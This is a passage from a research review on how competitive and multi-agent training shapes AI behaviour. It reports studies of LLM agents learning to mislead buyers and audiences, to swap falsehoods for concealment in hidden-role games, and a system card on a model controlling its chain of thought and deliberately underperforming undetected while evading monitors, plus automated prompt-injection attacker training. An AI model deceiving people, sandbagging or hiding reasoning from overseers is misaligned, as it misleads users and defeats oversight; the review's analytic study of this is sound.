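If lying saves the seller 3 and the deposit is 5, lying stops being profitable once buyers challenge more than 60 percent of false claims.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes markets for expert services in which GPT-5.1 sellers often defrauded customers because the customers paid attention mostly to prices rather than honesty. Inducing the sellers to give weight to others' outcomes reduced the dishonesty.

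### Training on what audiences prefer

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did change the weights, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the one the majority preferred. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the model to stay truthful.

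| Setting and model | Win rate against its untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. The best-known figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent on social media. Misleading sales pitches increased only slightly, in Qwen's case by about four in a test of 1,024 products. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading at the same time, so success with an audience does not always require more deception.

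Some of the headline comparisons also combine results from different models. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes from Llama with 22.3 percent more disinformation from Qwen.

In sales, Qwen's messages became more misleading although its win rate hardly changed, so the audience may not have been rewarding the lies. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself, but El and Zou compared their trained models only with the untrained model. The simulated audience also never found out that a claim was false, so it could not punish lying.

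### Honesty after games with hidden roles

Training a model in games that reward deception might make it less honest elsewhere. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained models to play Among Us, left optimising for truthfulness to future work. A study by He and colleagues did test honesty outside the games used to train Qwen3-4B. They used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which a model has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is discussing. GPT-6-Luna played the human and judged the answers.

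| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lies | Outright falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Imitation of winning players | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| 240 steps of reinforcement learning | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Outright falsehoods fell by half over training. About half of that decrease came from imitation, before the model had been rewarded for winning. During reinforcement learning, the model replaced falsehoods with partial lies, in which it concealed a fact or avoided the question. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. A test that counted only false statements would therefore have shown a large improvement in honesty.

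The model's lies changed in a similar way within the games. Between imitation and step 240, the share of hidden players' speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22 to 40 percent, while the share that stated a known falsehood fell from 13 to 7 percent. He and colleagues note that the record of the game can expose a false statement of fact, but usually not a false suspicion. A reward for winning may therefore favour lies that are harder to catch. By comparison, Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero misled players partly by leaving things out, although no reward for successful lies had shaped its messages.

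Researchers can also design a contest that favors honesty. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained agents against a monitor rewarded for exposing deception, and the agents deceived less.

### Learned deception, role-play and knowledge from text

A model that lies in a competition may have learned to lie by competing. It may also be playing a role that the game requires, or using what it learned about lying from text. These explanations can all be true at once, and the experiments do not separate them well.

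The models in *Evolving Deception* probably learned most of their deception from text, since nearly every agent lied before it had any experience of the contest. The revised instructions may also have mainly reminded the model of sales tactics it already knew. Kimi described its misleading claims as "bluffing", a standard practice in bargaining, as people often do.

Role-play matters most in games with hidden roles. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), a paper on training models to play Werewolf, calls deception in such games a game mechanic. An impostor that tells the truth about its role is playing badly, so lying in a game may reveal little about honesty elsewhere. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), the scores of 12 models on a standard honesty test did not reliably predict how often they won as impostors. Each extra 10 points of honesty went with about 8 percent lower odds of winning, but the 95 percent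 confidence interval ran from 20 percent lower to 6 percent higher, so the data fit a modest disadvantage or none.

The test that He and colleagues ran outside the games is better evidence of a learned change, because it compares the same model at different stages of training. But it also gives the model a role and a reason to hide something. To isolate the effect of rewarding deception, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same games, rewarding one for winning and the other for something unrelated to deception, such as making valid moves. They could then compare the copies' honesty in ordinary conversations that offer no reason to lie.

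The signalling robots described earlier avoid part of this problem because they began with random behaviour and no knowledge of language. Any misleading signals they developed must have come from selection. A pretrained language model can already deceive in many ways before it competes, so competition may only have to make some of them more common.

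## How competitive training differs from evolution and from a social life

An animal inherits a brain that selection shaped in its ancestors, then learns from its own encounters. Self-play usually merges these two processes, because each game adjusts the same network that plays the next one. It also lacks lasting relationships. A monkey deals with the same relatives and neighbours for years, while most agents in training start each game with no memory of the previous one.

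### One network instead of many genomes

Selection acts on an animal as a whole, through the number of offspring it leaves, and that number reflects the combined effect of thousands of genes. A gradient update is more precise because training estimates, for every weight in the network, whether a small increase or decrease would have made the rewarded actions more likely, and changes that weight accordingly.

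In self-play, the player in each new game also inherits what the network learned in earlier ones, whereas a monkey that discovers that screaming brings its mother running does not pass the trick on to its offspring through its genes. Self-play is therefore closer to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which parents pass on what they acquire during their lives, than to Darwin's.

The tradeoff for this speed is less variety. Copies of one network share its weaknesses, as the ring attack on KataGo showed. The exact match between simple learners and the replicator equation does not remove this difference, because the competing "types" there are a single learner's possible actions.

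Leibo and colleagues would reply that the two processes are alike in the ways that matter. They use "adaptive unit" for anything that adapts, whether a species, a learning agent or a whole society, and hold that many of the same principles apply to all of them. Evolution and reinforcement learning are both good at refining a behaviour that already exists, but a complex new behaviour rarely appears by chance. In both cases, a change in what rivals do can push a learner out of a solution that used to be good enough. This reply works well for questions about whether a contest escalates or cycles, but less well for questions about how an agent copes with strangers, where the missing variety matters most.

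Population training restores some of the variety. Malthusian reinforcement learning, one method that Leibo and colleagues describe, also restores the link between success and population size by making each group of agents grow in proportion to its rewards. A successful strategy soon has to work in a crowd, where food or space is short. This crowding can push agents out of mediocre solutions in which single learners get stuck. However, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that competition alone often fails to reach outcomes that require agents to cooperate.

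### Rewards that include relatives

Team games such as hide-and-seek allow only two relationships. Teammates receive the same reward, and opponents receive the opposite one. Animals have many degrees of common interest, partly because they share genes with some companions and not with others.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built this into the reward. They gave each agent a string of artificial genes and defined the relatedness $h_{ij}$ of two agents as the share of positions at which their genes match. Agent $i$ then receives

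$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij}\, r_j,$$

which is its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by relatedness. Suppose that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma costs an agent $c$ and gives its partner $b$. Cooperation then changes the agent's reward by $hb - c$, whatever the partner does, so it is worthwhile when $hb > c$. Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule.

The first experiment had 64 agents, one for each combination of six genes with two variants. Agents could recognise each opponent but not see its genes, so they had to learn by trial and error how to treat it. They learned to cooperate with the opponents that Hamilton's rule picks out, whereas with ordinary rewards they all defected. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, for example, the rule favours cooperation with anyone who shares at least three of the six genes, or 41 of the other 63 agents.

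In a second experiment, agents lived in eight communities of eight genetically identical agents and could not tell opponents apart. Cooperation was more common when most of an agent's connections were within its own community, as biologists expect of animals that settle near their birthplace.

The reward already contains Hamilton's rule, so the first experiment mainly confirms that the agents learned to maximise it. Animals don't add up their relatives' payoffs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how birth and suckling in mammals release oxytocin, which in turn releases other chemicals that make attachment to the infant rewarding, and how friendships and coalitions build on the same system. Evolution therefore supplies the rewards that animals learn from. In most training, a designer writes the reward, although the Capture the Flag agents had internal rewards that evolved.

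Rosseau and colleagues expect more interesting behaviour in larger worlds. For example, type A might share 60 percent of its genes with both B and C, while B and C share only 20 percent with each other. If food is scarce enough that only close relatives are worth helping, B and C become enemies and A has reason to help both. A might learn to keep the peace, or to join one side and eliminate the other. They also predict an arms race of strategies once agents can reproduce and mutate. The 2022 workshop paper *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula* had already made that prediction, which was still a hypothesis in 2025.

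### Strangers, companions and reputation

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish living in a crowd, where individuals affect whoever is near them, from having relationships, where it matters who the other individual is. An animal's alarm call that warns all the others is an example of the first. Self-play and most population training are closer to living in a crowd. AlphaStar played the same frozen opponents many times, but each game started fresh.

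Relationships create problems that do not arise from simply living among many others. As in McNally and Jackson's model, cooperation makes cheating advantageous, which makes it useful to detect cheats, and then to avoid detection. Rosseau and colleagues' agents could not develop this escalation because they remembered nothing their opponents had done and learned only from immediate rewards. They recognised their opponents, so they could favour relatives, but they could not hold past behaviour against anyone.

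The trust ratings in *When Agents Lie* and the merchants' reputations in Yang and colleagues' study provide some of what is missing. But the models' weights stayed the same, so the ratings and reputations were present only in the text the models read.

Closer social ties do not always produce cleverer individuals. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that social mammals in groups with closer kinship help more with one another's young, form fewer coalitions, and have smaller brains. The castes of ants and bees, which depend on one another completely, also have smaller brains. If this applies to artificial agents, members of a team with fully shared rewards may need less social skill than uneasy allies do.

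Their argument that social structure is a path to human-like AI therefore depends on combining competition for resources, arms races, relationships, copying and language, because each has had only partial success alone. Nobody has built such a system, so this is still a research proposal.

### Cultural memory as a way out of cycles

If rivals create new challenges for one another throughout the animal kingdom, it is puzzling that only humans have accumulated so much from them. Leibo and colleagues credit the long cultural memory that kept human contests from repeating themselves, and describe two self-reinforcing processes that may have contributed.

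Leibo and colleagues propose two possible feedback loops but do not test either. In the first, a growing population competes harder for food and land, which encourages new solutions. People copy the ones that work, and the population grows again. A large population is also less likely to lose a craft when one master dies. In the second, groups punish violent members, so over generations people become more tolerant of strangers. Tolerance makes it easier for language to develop, and language helps groups agree on whom to punish.

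The nearest equivalent to culture in training is the archive of old opponents that AlphaStar's league and the robots' Hall of Fame used. The archive stores the opponents but not the defences against them, so a network that has forgotten a defence must lose to the old opponent until it finds the defence again. A child, by contrast, can learn from its elders how to keep wolves away without ever having seen one. Pretraining gives a language model something closer to what the child gets from its elders, which may help explain why so many of the successful systems in games started from human records.

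Memory leads to progress, though, only if the game has higher levels of skill to reach, which rock-paper-scissors does not. Some forgetting is also harmless. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play alone, rediscovered several standard opening sequences that human experts use, then dropped some of them in favour of new variations. Leibo and colleagues presume that the old ones had proved inferior.

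Members of a culture can also copy one another too much. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that when inventing takes a lot of effort, imitators can displace inventors, leaving less worth imitating. Models trained repeatedly on their own output decline similarly, gradually losing the rarer parts of their original data.

### Where a strategy is kept

Much of the disagreement about whether a program "really" bluffs or plans comes from looking for the strategy in the wrong place.

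| System | Learned before the game | Worked out during the game |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek agents, AlphaStar | A network that turns observations into actions | Nothing beyond running the network |
| KataGo | A network that suggests moves and judges positions | A search through possible continuations |
| Pluribus | A blueprint strategy | A search for a better strategy, mostly after the first betting round |
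| Cicero | Networks that value positions, predict people's moves and write messages | A plan for every player's moves, revised with each message |
| Language models that reason | The model's weights | A written chain of thought |

The division depends partly on when the computing happens. With unlimited time, a program could solve Go by checking every line of play, and would need to store almost nothing. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* that AlphaZero instead did a great deal of computing in training and stored the results in its weights. A player with a good stored strategy can act quickly, but a search can correct some of its mistakes. When KataGo examined more positions, it won more often against the ring attack, but still not reliably.

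Hide-and-seek agents lock ramps away before any seeker has moved, without writing out any reasoning, so strategic behaviour doesn't require an explicit plan. A similar habit in a language model might not appear in its chain of thought.

A model with innocent written reasoning may be acting on a habit rather than a hidden plan. The habit may be as simple as the one Byrne attributes to the screaming monkey. It may also be rigid, like that of the simulated runners that fell over when an opponent lay down. A language model may have learned the habit from text rather than from competition. Researchers could test for stored habits by giving a model the same decisions with and without written reasoning, both before and after it trains against rivals. If the model bluffs more after training even when it must answer without written reasoning, the change is stored in its weights.

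Recent evidence suggests that models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary text, and takes this to mean that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A stored habit would be enough for such tasks. However, most of these findings come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that it evades them by habit or that it learned to do so through competition.

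### What developers disclose about the leading models

The companies describe much less competition in their accounts of training than the research on games might suggest. OpenAI's summary of how it trained Astra covers varied data and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to think before it answers, but does not mention other agents.

OpenAI does report using competition to train Astra against prompt injection. It trained Astra against an automated attacker, extending its work on GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks, which plant malicious instructions in material such as web pages, up from 96.23 percent. In separate tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give harmful help, Astra also did well against attackers not used in its training.

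OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing as some of its largest post-training runs and used it in training the models it releases. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as calling GPT-Red's training self-play, but "population training" is a better description because the attacker and defenders are different models. The description of Astra's own training does not specify whether the attacker kept learning while Astra did.

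The contest is also narrow. The released model is the defender, and it learns to ignore hostile instructions and finish its task. This is more like a bird learning to reject cuckoo eggs than a monkey learning to manage its companions.

Anthropic describes the training of Claude Opus 5, which it released earlier in 2026, in similarly general terms. It pretrained the model on a proprietary mix of internet text, other datasets and material written by other models. It then trained the model further, aiming to make its behaviour fit the values in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anthropic doesn't mention self-play or rival agents in this account. It did test Opus 5 in groups of agents, but those tests are not evidence of how the model learned.

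The Chinese company Moonshot AI is more open about training with several agents, and its method is cooperative. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, introduced Agent Swarm, in which a model splits a task into parts and has several agents work on them at once. According to Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, only the coordinator, the agent that assigns the work, learns, while the others stay frozen. The coordinator's reward depends on the final result, on whether the agents worked in parallel, and on how many subtasks they completed. Without the reward for parallel work, the coordinator might give everything to one agent. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* describes a newer version, trained the same way, that directs up to 300 agents. The coordinator learns to manage the other agents, but they don't compete with it or learn to respond to it.

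Training on practical tasks can reach a very large scale without any social partner. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Kimi K3 practised in 51 million sandboxes, which are small virtual computers. An agent can act in a sandbox and learn from the results, but there isn't necessarily anyone else there to interact with.

The models received at least the training these accounts describe, and may have received more, because companies treat much of their training as a trade secret. A model may have played competitive games even if a short summary does not mention them. At present, training against attackers is the only competitive training that these accounts clearly disclose.

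### Self-play without a social partner

Even if a company reported using self-play, the term might not refer to anything social. In Cowsik and colleagues' experiment, two small networks began with random weights and never trained on human text. The generator wrote short computer programs, and the learner tried to predict their output one byte at a time.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but adding random bytes can make any program unpredictable without teaching the learner anything. So they compared the direction in which each new sequence would push the learner's weights with the direction in which those weights had moved over the second half of training so far. The generator received a higher reward for sequences that the learner could still learn from and that built on what the learner had shown it could learn.

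This produced an autocurriculum. The generator was writing programs for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while 164 million programs drawn at random included none. The learner also became steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and music, although it had trained on none of them. Learners that received randomly chosen programs in the same language improved much more slowly, so the generator's adaptation sped up learning. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so nobody knows whether the method works at larger sizes.

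The generator is more like a tutor than a rival because it is rewarded when the learner makes progress. The learner only makes predictions and never acts or earns a reward, so it has no history of interaction of its own.

To explain their results, Cowsik and colleagues propose that a model's prediction error has the form

$$L = L_0 + a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,W^{-\beta} + c\,S^{-\gamma}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the model, $S$ is how much it has learned about patterns found in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, and $W$ is how much it has learned about one particular world. $L_0$ is the error that training cannot remove, and the other letters are constants. Self-play can keep increasing $S$ but not $W$, because facts about a particular world have to come from contact with that world.

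The same distinction helps to explain DORA's trouble in Diplomacy, because the conventions it lacked were facts about a particular group of players.

### The case for experience, and a reply

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known argument that models need to learn by acting. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that imitation cannot take a model far beyond what people already know, and that developers are running out of human text good enough to improve a strong model. An agent's own experience does not run out this way, because it changes as the agent improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

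Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions, so a tutoring agent would learn from its students' exam results and not from an expert's opinion of its lessons. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to discover others. They point out that an agent that learned only from the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and would need experiments to find out that it was wrong.

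Silver and Sutton make a strong case for acting and being rewarded for the outcome, the first two conditions of an interactive history. They say much less about rivals. Most of the rewards they mention, such as heart rate or carbon dioxide levels, would be available to an agent that never met another learner. They treat other people as part of the agent's surroundings, remarking that a dog learns entirely from experience but that its experience includes people.

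Critics have focused on what goals such agents would learn. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, accepts the main prediction but argues that an agent able to adapt to its surroundings could also adapt to being watched. It might learn which actions make people intervene, then hide those actions. Silver and Sutton propose using users' feedback to correct a badly chosen reward, but the post replies that misleading feedback could make the reward worse. *Entry #3*, another blog post, calls their paper a "manifesto of unsubstantiated optimism".

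If overseers change their methods whenever they catch an agent cheating, and the agent keeps learning from being caught, they are in an arms race even if nobody intended one. Long experience with others who respond to what it does would help the agent in that race, so its overseers might prefer it to have less of that experience.

### The main systems and the four conditions

The table shows whether each system's training met the four conditions of an interactive history, leaving out later tests. As before, a frozen copy counts as adapting if newer copies replace it. The entries for GPT-6 Astra are based on OpenAI's published description. None of the game-playing systems learned among partners it would recognise and meet again after a game ended, so even a system with "yes" for all four conditions would have had much less of a social life than a primate in a group.

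| System | Acts | Rewarded for the outcome | Others adapt | Others are not copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey robots | Yes | Through selection only | Yes | Yes |
| Hide-and-seek agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaStar's main agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: separate agents that began from the same imitation |
| KataGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pluribus | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
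| DORA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diplodocus, and Cicero's choice of moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but human records partly stand in |
| Cicero's messages | No | No | No | No |
| Language models in SPIRAL and MARSHAL | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-4B trained against Gemma | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-Red | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in training against attackers |
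| Kimi K2.6's coordinating agent | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Learner in self-play pretraining | No | No | Yes | Yes |
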